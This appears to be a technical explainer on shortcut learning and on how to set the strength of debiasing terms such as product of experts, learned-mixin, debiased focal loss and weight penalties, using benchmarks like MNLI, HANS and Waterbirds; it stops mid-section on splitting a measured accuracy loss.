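# Choosing the strength of a debiasing term when in-distribution accuracy and robustness to shift conflict

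## Shortcuts, debiasing terms and the two test sets

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right label in a model's training data but predicts it differently, or not at all, in other data. A debiasing term is an addition or change to the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that discourages the model from relying on a shortcut. Its strength is a number that sets how much the term counts. Raising the strength often improves accuracy on data where the shortcut fails but lowers it on data like the training data, so someone has to choose a value.

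### A model that relies on shared words

A well-studied case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The MNLI dataset, also written MultiNLI, contains 392,702 training pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and trained it further on MNLI. It reached 84% accuracy on the MNLI test set.

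They then tested the same model on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs that they had generated from templates. All the words of each hypothesis also appear in its premise, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge", for example. BERT scored between 95% and 99% on the pairs where the hypothesis follows and between 4% and 16% on the rest, depending on the sentence pattern. Guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object.

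The MNLI training data help explain this behaviour. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the rule "shared words mean entailment" and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them with a second crude rule about negation. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, so its sentences are not impossibly hard. Crowd workers scored only 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves of the set, which suggests that the overlap rule did not cause their mistakes.

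*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. "Shortcut" can also mean the cue that the rule relies on, which is the grass in this example and the shared words in MNLI.

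In-distribution accuracy, or clean-test accuracy, is accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. In this example, it is the 84% on MNLI. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on a test set where the shortcut is absent, random or reversed. HANS is such a set because every pair has complete word overlap, so overlap carries no information about the label. The baseline is the same model trained by minimising average loss with no debiasing term, which many papers call empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

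A single score on a shifted test set can hide very low accuracy on some kinds of example. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 50% on HANS overall, and published baselines are not much higher. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports 61.1% for ordinarily trained BERT. A recent re-run in *UNMASK* (2026) gave 52.4% overall, but only between 1% and 10% on the three kinds of pair where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

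For this reason researchers often split the data into groups of examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut feature. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a different shortcut, the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis, which is associated with contradiction. They divided MNLI into six groups by its three labels and whether the hypothesis contained one of these words. Their baseline had 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% in its worst group. HANS has no official groups of this kind, but *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) treats the non-entailment half of HANS as the counterpart of a worst group.

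### The general objective

Most debiasing methods fit, exactly or loosely, one template:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_debias(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. L_task is the ordinary loss, which is high when the model gives the correct labels low probability. L_debias is the debiasing term, which is high when the model appears to be using the shortcut, and λ is the strength of that term. In particular methods, the symbol for the strength is w, γ or α. Some of these methods reweight the training examples or combine the model with a second one instead of adding a penalty, so the strength may appear elsewhere in the formula.

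Many methods first train a bias-only model, a weak model given only the shortcut features, to tell which examples the shortcut can solve. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used a linear classifier for HANS with five features, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the premise.

At λ = 0 the debiasing term drops out and training produces the baseline. As λ grows, relying on the shortcut adds more to the total loss, and at some point the model can lower the total more by using other evidence in the input. A very large λ makes the task loss almost irrelevant. Training then reduces the debiasing term in whatever way is easiest, which may mean discarding useful information along with the cue (shared words are fair evidence of entailment in most ordinary text) or using the cue backwards. Accuracy can then fall on both test sets. Clark and colleagues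 saw a model use a cue backwards in an experiment where a marker planted in MNLI hypotheses usually gave away the label. After training with one debiasing method, the model gave the label indicated by the marker an average probability of 22.5% on examples where the marker was unreliable, when an unbiased model would have given 33%. That method had no adjustable strength, so a high λ was not the cause, but too much correction would produce the same kind of error.

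### The recurring datasets

Debiasing experiments often reuse the same few datasets, most of them from 2017 to 2019. Each has a known shortcut and a test set on which that shortcut fails.

In MNLI, the shortcut is word overlap between premise and hypothesis. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but half the examples are labeled non-entailment.

**The SNLI and MNLI hard sets.** SNLI is an older inference dataset whose premises are image captions. For both datasets, crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label and developed habits, such as adding a negation to produce a contradiction. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It correctly labeled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common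 label. The hard sets are the test examples that this classifier got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that these examples may still contain other cues.

**QQP and PAWS.** The task in Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is to decide whether two questions are paraphrases, and the shortcut is again word overlap. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT trained on QQP scored 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so labeling every pair a paraphrase would score about the same.

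**VQA-CP.** In visual question answering, the shortcut is the first few words of the question, which are often enough to guess the answer without the picture. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) re-splits two existing datasets so that the common answers for each question type differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. Always giving the most common training answer for the question type scores 32% on the original VQA v2 split and 9% on the new one.

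**Adversarial SQuAD.** SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the answer is always a stretch of the paragraph. The shortcut is to answer from whichever sentence shares the most words with the question. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) adds a distractor sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. One question is about a quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model changed its answer from John Elway, which is correct, to Jeff Dean after the paper added a sentence mentioning Jeff Dean and "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The set has two versions. AddSent uses whichever of up to five distractors hurts a model most, and AddOneSent uses a random one. Human scores fell by only 3.4 points on AddOneSent.

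Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting photographed birds out of their backgrounds and pasting them onto land or water scenes. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background is the shortcut. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the smallest training group, waterbirds on land, at 56 of 4,795 images, or 1.2%. A model could therefore misclassify every such bird and lose only about one point of average accuracy. Researchers usually calculate in-distribution accuracy for Waterbirds by weighting the accuracy on each group in the balanced test set by that group's share of the training data.

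The table gives scores for models trained without debiasing. The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. All other scores are percentages.

| Data | Model | In-distribution | Shifted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI; HANS, non-entailed pairs | BERT | 84 | 4 to 16 | McCoy and colleagues |
| SNLI; hard set | DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | Gururangan and colleagues |
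| MNLI (matched); hard set | DIIN | 77.0 | 64.1 | Gururangan and colleagues |
| QQP; PAWS | BERT | over 90 | 33 | Zhang and colleagues |
| VQA v2; VQA-CP v2 | Stacked Attention Network | 52.0 | 25.0 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| SQuAD; AddSent | average of 16 models | 75.4 | 36.4 | Jia and Liang |
| Waterbirds; worst group | ResNet50 | 97.3 | 60.0 | Sagawa and colleagues |

Unlike in the other rows, the two scores in the VQA row come from separately trained models, one for each way of splitting the data.

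These benchmarks are old and the models are small by current standards, but researchers still use them. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tunes LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI and tests them on HANS. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) addresses a complication that large language models add. Their pretraining text may already contain the benchmark items, so a good score on altered inputs can reflect memorisation as well as a shortcut.

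An unfamiliar dataset does not necessarily measure shifted accuracy in the sense used here. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models by their scores on several datasets and, separately, by how far they relied on known shortcuts. The rank correlation was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, and 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation set, which involves no shift. The likely reason is that the datasets share shortcuts with SQuAD, so a model can rely on them and still score well.

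### A gain on one test set and a loss on the other

Clark and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model on SQuAD with and without debiasing. Their strongest method combines the model with a bias-only model during training and adds a penalty, with weight w, that keeps the bias-only model from dropping out of the combination. With w = 2.0, F1 rose from 42.54 to 51.84 on AddSent but fell from 80.61 to 75.94 on the ordinary SQuAD development set. Without the penalty, the same method scored 42.25 on AddSent and 80.39 on the development set, both close to the baseline, so the gain and the loss appeared only with the penalty.

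The gain of 9.3 points is probably an overestimate. Clark and colleagues made the bias-only model behind it ignore pronouns and numbers because they knew that the distractor sentences never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. A version without that adjustment scored worse on both sets, at 48.30 and 74.14. They also report choosing w on the test set itself because they lacked suitable development data.

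Even at face value, the two pairs of scores do not settle which model is better. Someone who expects ordinary SQuAD questions would keep the baseline, and someone who expects many misleading sentences would take the debiased model. A value of w between 0 and 2.0 might suit a third person better than either. The strength finally chosen, with the pair of accuracies it gives, is the operating point. Getting to one involves several decisions, roughly in this order:

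1. Which debiasing method to use, and what its strength setting changes during training.
2. Whether the conflict is real. A drop in in-distribution accuracy can also come from random variation between training runs or from a flaw in the method.
3. Which strengths to try, and how many times to train at each. The resulting pairs of accuracies form the trade-off curve.
4. Which selection data to use, meaning the data on which to compare the candidate strengths before the final test. Most shifted test sets have no development set, as Utama and colleagues noted. Where group annotations are missing, one substitute is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the label where the model does worst.
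5. Which rule picks the operating point. This depends on the shifted share, the fraction of cases in deployment that resemble the shifted test set, and on what each kind of error costs.
6. Whether the chosen strength also helps, or at least does no harm, with shortcuts and shifts that played no part in the selection.
7. Whether another method would give the same gain for a smaller loss, or allow the choice to wait until after training.

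## How the strength setting acts inside common methods

Debiasing methods apply their strength setting in different places, so the same value can produce mild debiasing in one method and very strong debiasing in another.

In ordinary training, the main model turns a score for each label into probabilities p, and the loss on one example is −log p_y, where y is the correct label. A training step raises the correct label's score in proportion to 1 − p_y, the size of the gradient on that score, so an example has little further influence once the model gives its correct label a high probability. Methods with a bias-only model change this factor using b_y, the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. If b_y is close to 1, the shortcut alone is enough to predict the correct label.

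### Product of experts

Product of experts multiplies the main model's probability for each label by the bias-only model's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Training computes the loss on this product but uses it to update only the main model, which then works alone at test time. Clark and colleagues call the method "bias product". Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, proposed the same combination, and for some experiments they added a multiplier α that sets how much the bias-only model counts:

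p̂ = softmax(log p + α · log b)

At α = 0 the bias-only model drops out and training is ordinary. At α = 1 the formula is the plain product.

The gradient on the correct label's score is now 1 − p̂_y instead of 1 − p_y. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe the two extremes. When the bias-only model is certain of the correct label, p̂_y is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the example has no effect on training. When the bias-only model gives every label equal probability, its contribution cancels out of the product and the gradient is 1 − p_y again.

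The table shows what happens in between. It assumes three labels, a main model that still gives each a probability of one third, and a bias-only model that gives 0.9 to one label and 0.05 to each of the others.

| α | Gradient when the shortcut is right (b_y = 0.9) | Gradient when the shortcut is wrong (b_y = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.997 |

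At α = 1, an example that contradicts the shortcut has about ten times the influence of one that fits it. At α = 2, the ratio is about 160.

The multiplier also changes which predictions minimise the loss. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the best main model under the plain product gives each label a probability proportional to P/b, where P is the label's true probability given the whole input. With a multiplier, this becomes P/b^α. Suppose there are two labels, the shortcut favours one with probability 0.8, and the rest of the input is uninformative. The best main model gives the favoured label 0.8 at α = 0, 0.67 at α = 0.5, and 0.5 at α = 1, which is the right answer for a model that ignores the shortcut. At α = 2 it gives 0.2, so the shortcut now counts as evidence against the label. Real training only approaches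 this minimum, but predictions shift in the same direction.

The neutral value of 1 depends on the shortcut and the rest of the input being independent given the label, an assumption Clark and colleagues state in their derivation. In their experiment, the model used a planted marker backwards because they deliberately broke this assumption. They added a second marker, not available to the bias-only model, that indicated whether the first was reliable. When the first marker was unreliable, the main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's expected contribution from its own output, because this improved the product.

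Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried values of α from 0.4 to 5 with BERT and from 0.02 to 5 with InferSent, an older recurrent sentence encoder. They picked a separate value for each dataset they transferred the model to, reasoning that the datasets contain different amounts of the training set's bias.

### Learned-mixin and its entropy penalty

Clark and colleagues designed a second method, learned-mixin, for cases where the shortcut is more reliable on some examples than on others. It replaces the fixed multiplier with a function g(x) that the main model learns along with everything else:

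p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

The gradient is the same as in a product of experts with α = g(x). The formula keeps g(x) from going below zero, so the model cannot reverse the bias-only model's predictions. In the experiment with two markers, g(x) was 0.00 when the second marker showed that the first was unreliable and 1.91 on average otherwise. On average, the main model gave the label indicated by an unreliable marker a probability of 34.5%, close to the unbiased 33%.

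Learned-mixin can fail because two outcomes of training give the same combined predictions, and so the same low loss. The bias-only model can supply the shortcut while the main model learns something else, or the main model can learn the shortcut itself and set g(x) to zero, which amounts to ordinary training. On Adversarial SQuAD, g(x) averaged only 0.13, which is why learned-mixin scored about the same as the baseline there.

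The entropy penalty makes the second solution more expensive. It adds this term to the loss:

R = w · H(softmax(g(x) · log b))

H is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal, as they are when g(x) is zero. A larger w therefore pushes g(x) up. For example, if the bias-only model gives three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.10 at g = 0, 0.64 at g = 1, 0.16 at g = 2 and below 0.001 at g = 5. The penalty does not depend on the correct label, so it also raises g(x) on examples where the shortcut is wrong, and only the task loss counteracts this.

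With the penalty, the average of g(x) on Adversarial SQuAD rose to 5.16. The bias-only model was weak and gave every word in a sentence the same score, so Clark and colleagues suggest that the main model could often scale it by large values. A multiplier of 5.16 would be extreme for a confident bias-only model. The average also rose, from 0.25 to 5.01, on TriviaQA-CP, a question-answering dataset that they built by leaving one kind of question, such as questions about locations, out of the training data.

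Setting w to zero removes the penalty but leaves learned-mixin in place, so it does not always reproduce the baseline. On VQA-CP, the baseline scored 39.18%, learned-mixin without the penalty scored 48.69%, and learned-mixin with the penalty scored 52.05%. In that experiment, g(x) followed the bias-only model's expected accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and did not collapse.

### Debiased focal loss

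The other method of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues leaves the main model's predictions alone and gives each training example a weight:

L = −(1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y

The method multiplies the ordinary gradient on each example by (1 − b_y)^γ. At γ = 0 every weight is 1, so training is ordinary. At γ = 1 the method is the same as a reweighting baseline that Clark and colleagues had used. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2 in most of their experiments.

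| b_y | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

At γ = 1, an example that the shortcut half solves (b_y = 0.5) counts 5 times as much as one that it almost fully solves (b_y = 0.9). The ratio rises to 25 at γ = 2 and to 125 at γ = 3, where examples with b_y = 0.9 have almost no influence on training.

No single γ makes every shortcut uninformative. For example, one of the markers that Clark and colleagues planted in MNLI matches the label 80% of the time. A perfect bias-only model would give b_y = 0.8 on the matching examples and 0.1 on the others. After weighting with γ = 1, the label that the marker indicates still has 47% of the total weight. With γ = 2 it has 16%, so the marker has become evidence against that label. The marker is uninformative when the share is one third, which happens at γ ≈ 1.4. Another of their markers matches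 the label only 3% of the time, which makes it useful for ruling out a label. For this marker, b_y is about 0.5 on almost all examples, so the weights are nearly equal and it takes γ ≈ 4.4 to make the marker uninformative.

The results of Clark and colleagues, who used γ = 1, agree with this arithmetic. A model that ignores the marker should score the same whether the marker is informative or random. Reweighting cut the gap between these two scores from 17.1 points to 7.3 for the first marker, but only from 15.5 to 12.9 for the second. The plain product of experts, without any adjustment, left gaps of only 5.1 and 3.1 points. Another scheme, which Xiong and colleagues call Inverse-Reweight, weights each example by 1/b_y. With an accurate bias-only model, this makes either marker exactly uninformative, but it can give very large weights to a few examples.

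### Upweighting minority or misclassified examples

Where group annotations exist, a simpler approach is to multiply the loss on the rare groups by a constant. This constant is the strength, and setting it to 1, rather than 0, gives ordinary training. Raising it doesn't change the gradient on examples that the shortcut solves, but it reduces their share of the total gradient.

The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, and 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water. Upweighting the rare groups by a factor of 19 makes them count about as much as the common ones for both kinds of bird, so the background no longer predicts the label. With a factor of 100, the 56 waterbirds on land count as 5,600 images, more than the 3,498 landbirds on land, so a land background then predicts a waterbird.

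Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't need group annotations. It trains one model normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. This assumes that those examples mostly contradict the shortcut, which is plausible if networks learn shortcuts faster than the real signal. However, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that this condition lacks a theoretical justification. The paper analyses a small artificial problem and proves that the shortcut eventually dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. But if the correlation is perfect, no training example contradicts the shortcut, so JTT has nothing useful to upweight.

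Experiments give mixed support to the assumption. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) compared JTT with ordinary training, selecting the settings without group annotations. On Waterbirds, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 80.3% to 86.7% and left average accuracy unchanged at 93.3%. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with groups defined by diagnosis, race and gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% to 60.4%, but average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 75.2%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell from 45.6% to 40.6% and average accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%. One possible reason is that many of the first model's errors on CelebA came from unclear or mislabelled photographs and had little to do with the shortcut.

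### Penalties on outputs, gradients and features

Additive penalties follow the general template most closely. Many of them penalise a general property of the model, such as confidence or large weights, without any information about which cue is the shortcut. The hope is that the shortcut is responsible for that property.

**Outputs.** One penalty on a model's outputs is (λ/2) · f(x)², where λ is the strength setting and f(x) is the score of a two-label classifier, positive for one label and negative for the other. On an example that the model gets right, the task loss pushes the score away from zero and the penalty pushes it back with force λ · |f(x)|. For a single example, the two balance when the model gives the correct label a probability of about 84% at λ = 0.1 and about 60% at λ = 1. The penalty limits the model's confidence whether that confidence comes from a shortcut or from a good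 reason.

Raising λ further doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that with a strong penalty the classifier draws the same boundary as one trained with squared error. The reason is that a large λ keeps f(x) small, and for small f(x) the total loss is approximately

(λ/2) · (f(x) − y/(2λ))² + constant

with y equal to 1 or −1. This is squared-error regression on a shrunken copy of the labels, and shrinking the labels does not move the point where f(x) changes sign.

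Squared-error training can itself follow the shortcut. In the linear model of Lim and colleagues, the training examples form clusters, and in the simplest case the weight of the feature that belongs to cluster k is

π_k · m_k / (v + π_k · m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is its distance from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. With m_k = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. Since most training examples fit the shortcut, its features get the larger weights. The difference disappears only as v approaches zero, but Lim and colleagues point out that the variance in real datasets is not small.

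**Gradients.** Other penalties limit how quickly the output changes with an internal feature. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) applies the largest penalty to the internal features that correlate most strongly with the label. This needs no shortcut annotations, but it assumes that shortcut features correlate with the label more strongly than genuine ones do in the training data. If a genuine feature is the best predictor, a higher λ would suppress that feature first.

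The most common penalties act on the model's weights. L1 regularisation penalises their absolute values and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. L2 regularisation penalises their squares and tends to spread weight over correlated features.

### When regularisation suppresses the wrong features

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied penalties on feature weights when the inputs include known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcuts. Known concepts are features that an expert has identified as causes of the outcome. Unknown concepts are also causes, but nobody has labeled them as such, and a feature extractor delivers them mixed with the shortcuts. The researchers applied the L1 and L2 penalties only to this mixture. They also tested EYE, which combines the two penalties in a way that favours known concepts,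 and causal effect regularisation, an L2 penalty whose weight on each feature is 1 divided by the feature's estimated effect on the outcome.

In the synthetic data, the outcome was a linear combination of two known and two unknown concepts. The shortcut was correlated with other variables in the training set and random in the test set. When it correlated only with the known concepts, all four penalties removed it from a linear model, because the unpenalised known concepts already contained all its information. When it also correlated with the unknown concepts, L1, L2 and EYE failed to remove it and increased the model's dependence on it. They also failed when the shortcut was a noisy copy of the outcome.

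A penalty can make matters worse. Suppose the outcome is u₁ + u₂, where both are unknown concepts, and the shortcut s always equals u₁ + u₂ in the training data. Many combinations of weights then fit the data perfectly, and even a weak penalty determines which one the model learns. The correct weights on u₁, u₂ and s are 1, 1 and 0. Among the combinations that fit, the L1 penalty is smallest at 0, 0 and 1, so the model uses only the shortcut. The L2 penalty is smallest at 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Increasing λ doesn't fix this, because it strengthens the same penalty that favors the wrong weights.

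Hong and colleagues also claim to prove that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut, but this claim does not fit this example or their own experiment. Their proof shows only that L2 shrinks certain combinations of weights, and a single weight can still grow while those combinations shrink. They also advise standardising all features, on the assumption that the two coefficients linking the shortcut to a known and an unknown concept then sum to 1. But if the concepts are uncorrelated, the squares of the coefficients sum to 1 instead, and the paper's condition for L1 to succeed fails whenever both coefficients are positive.

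Causal effect regularisation worked in all three synthetic cases, but Hong and colleagues set the estimated effects already knowing which feature was the shortcut. They used 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which makes the penalty on the shortcut a thousand times as large. In the small example above, this would cut the shortcut's weight to 0.002. The result shows that a penalty works when someone already knows which feature to penalise. A wrongly low estimate for a genuine cause would penalise that cause just as heavily.

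They then varied the strength on three real datasets with constructed shortcuts. If it was too low, none of the penalties removed the shortcut, and if it was too high, the model lost its predictive ability as well. What happened in between depended on the dataset:

- In Colored-MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its label in training and is reversed in the test set. Raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, by nearly 0.9. So large a change is possible because a model that relies on colour ranks almost every test pair backwards.
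- In MNLI, they arranged for all contradictions in the training set to contain negation words. Strengths above 0.01 reduced the use of these words but also harmed the predictions.
- In hospital records from MIMIC, the task was to predict the length of a stay in intensive care. The shortcuts were variables generated from the answer itself, and the penalties had difficulty removing them.

The penalties were less effective in neural networks. When Hong and colleagues applied them to the first layer of a small network, the penalties failed even where the shortcut correlated only with known concepts, probably because later layers can compensate for small first-layer weights by scaling up their effect.

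### Why a value does not carry over

Clark and colleagues list the entropy weight w they used in each experiment. They chose these weights on the test sets, so some of the differences may be noise, but the largest weight is 400 times the smallest.

| Experiment | w |
|---|---|
| Planted marker that rules out a label | 0.005 |
| Planted marker that is only sometimes reliable | 0.005 |
| Planted marker that usually matches the label | 0.01 |
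| HANS, recurrent model | 0.03 |
| HANS, BERT | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA-CP, questions about people | 0.2 |
| VQA-CP | 0.36 |
| TriviaQA-CP, questions about locations | 0.4 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, both bias-only models | 2.0 |

Part of the spread in w comes from the tasks, because the penalty is an entropy and its size depends on the number of possible answers. MNLI has three labels, while a SQuAD model chooses among all the words of a paragraph. The shortcut also affects w. The HANS experiment with the recurrent model uses the same task, labels and main model as the planted markers, but its w is three to six times as high.

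The main model can make just as much difference. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained two models on SNLI with debiased focal loss at γ = 2. BERT lost 1.0 point on the ordinary test set and gained 2.5 on the hard set, while InferSent lost 10.7 and gained 4.1. Both bias-only models were small classifiers that saw only the hypothesis, though they were not identical.

The benefit of debiasing also depends on how strongly the shortcut and the label are correlated in the training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied how often the two occurred together in training, then tested on data where the relation was reversed. Debiasing helped little when the correlation was moderate. On a set of retinal scans, improvements appeared at a correlation of about 90% to 93% and reached 40% to 50% in AUC at 98%. A strength tuned on a dataset with an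 extreme shortcut may therefore be a poor choice for one with a mild shortcut.

### The confidence of the bias-only model

The bias-only model can change the effective strength even when the task, main model and value of α stay the same. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A bias-only model that is over-confident, meaning it is right less often than its probabilities imply, has the same effect as a higher α.

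For a product of experts, this equivalence is exact. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct over-confidence, divides a model's scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the result, so using temperature T is the same as setting α to 1/T. Xiong and colleagues varied T from 0.7 to 1.5 on MNLI, which corresponds to lowering α from 1.4 to 0.67. The main model's in-distribution accuracy rose as the bias-only model became less confident.

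They also derived the condition under which debiasing changes a prediction on ordinary data. With two labels, let P be the probability of the more likely label given the whole input, and let b be the bias-only model's probability for that label. The debiased model compares P/b with (1 − P)/(1 − b), so it switches to the other label exactly when b is greater than P. If P is 0.85 and a calibrated bias-only model gives 0.8, the prediction stays the same. If an over-confident one gives 0.95, the prediction changes, although the shortcut is no more informative than before. They also proved that once the calibration error exceeds a threshold, accuracy without the shortcut falls as the error grows.

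Xiong and colleagues calibrated the bias-only model before training the main model. The baseline scored 84.2% on MNLI and 61.2% on HANS, averaged over five runs. An ordinary product of experts scored 82.8% and 68.1%. After calibration with a more flexible method than temperature scaling, the same product scored 84.1% and 70.7%. The 2.6-point gain on HANS from calibration is smaller than the standard deviation between runs before calibration, which was 3.4 points. The 1.3-point recovery on MNLI is clearer, since the standard deviations were 0.3 to 0.4 points.

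Calibration can also have the opposite effect. A bias-only model given only the hypothesis was under-confident, and calibrating it lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%, as the theory predicts for a stronger correction. With learned-mixin, which the theorems do not cover because it learns its own multiplier, calibration lowered HANS accuracy from 65.5% to 62.7%. Results on image classification were inconsistent. For a product of experts, though, calibrating the bias-only model first gives α a more stable meaning.

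### Symbols that mean different things

The same name or letter can refer to different settings. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, recommends λ = 1.5 for a "product of experts" that is really a form of reweighting. The method divides each example's weight by the bias-only model's highest probability raised to the power λ, whether or not that model's top label is correct. Examples on which the shortcut is confidently wrong therefore lose weight too, although a debiased model should learn most from them. There is also little evidence for the recommended value, because the paper's curve of results against λ is a simulation.

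The letter α also has several meanings. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the share of the loss that comes from softened labels, so it cannot exceed 1, and reports that 0.9 was too strong. In a product of experts, an α of 0.9 gives slightly weaker debiasing than the plain product.

In some papers a larger λ means weaker debiasing. The ShortcutProbe method of Zheng and colleagues first looks for features that lead a trained model to give examples of different classes the same prediction. It then retrains the model's last layer to minimise

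λ · L_ori / L_spu

where L_ori is the ordinary loss and L_spu is the loss when the model sees only the suspected shortcut features. Training should make L_spu large, so that these features no longer predict the label. Zheng and colleagues write that "As λ increases, the regularization strength decreases." They chose values from 1 to 50, with the highest for CheXpert. Yet λ multiplies the whole fraction, so by the formula it does not change the balance between the two losses at all. It scales every gradient equally, much as a different learning rate would. Their plot of results also includes a point at λ = 0, which stands for training without L_spu. From left to right, the plot therefore runs from no debiasing to what they describe as the strongest setting and then to weaker ones.

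## Finding out whether the conflict is real

A debiasing term can lower in-distribution accuracy in two ways. It can stop the model from using a shortcut that gives correct answers the model cannot get from other evidence. This loss is unavoidable for that model and data. The term may also weaken useful features or leave the model with too little to learn from. A better method or setting could avoid this second loss, so it doesn't justify accepting lower accuracy.

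### A model with two cues

Suppose a task has two labels and a model can use two cues, a core cue and a shortcut. The core cue is right 80% of the time, both in distribution and under shift. The shortcut is right 90% of the time in distribution but only 50% under shift. When the cues agree, the model gives their shared answer. When they disagree, it follows the shortcut in a fraction r of cases and the core cue in the rest.

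With two labels, exactly one cue is right whenever they disagree. A model that switches from the core cue to the shortcut on every disagreement therefore changes its accuracy by the difference between the two cues' accuracies. That is 90 − 80 = 10 points in distribution and 50 − 80 = −30 points under shift. For values of r in between:

in-distribution accuracy = 80 + 10r

shifted accuracy = 80 − 30r

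| r | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 65 |
| 0 | 80 | 80 |

Ordinary training favours r = 1. If the cues make their errors independently, they disagree on 26 of every 100 in-distribution examples, and the shortcut is right on 18 of those 26. Debiasing lowers r, which raises accuracy under shift by three points for each point of in-distribution accuracy lost. A debiased model that scores 77% on both test sets has also lost 3 points on each unnecessarily, because r = 0 gives 80% on both.

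The size of the unavoidable loss depends on how well the model uses the core cue. If a better model raised the core cue's accuracy to 85%, the formulas would become 85 + 5r and 85 − 35r, and giving up the shortcut would lower in-distribution accuracy by 5 points instead of 10. At 95%, they would be 95 − 5r and 95 − 45r, so lowering r would improve both accuracies and there would be no conflict. The conflict would also disappear if the model could detect shifted inputs, since it could use the shortcut on ordinary inputs, with 90% accuracy, and the core cue on shifted ones, with 80%.

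### Splitting a measured loss

For most real datasets, nobody knows how accurate a model would be if it ignored the shortcut but was otherwise just as good. Clark and colleagues could measure this in their MNLI experiments with planted markers, because they could also train a model on data with random markers. Random markers don't help predict the label, and that model learns from every example at full weight.

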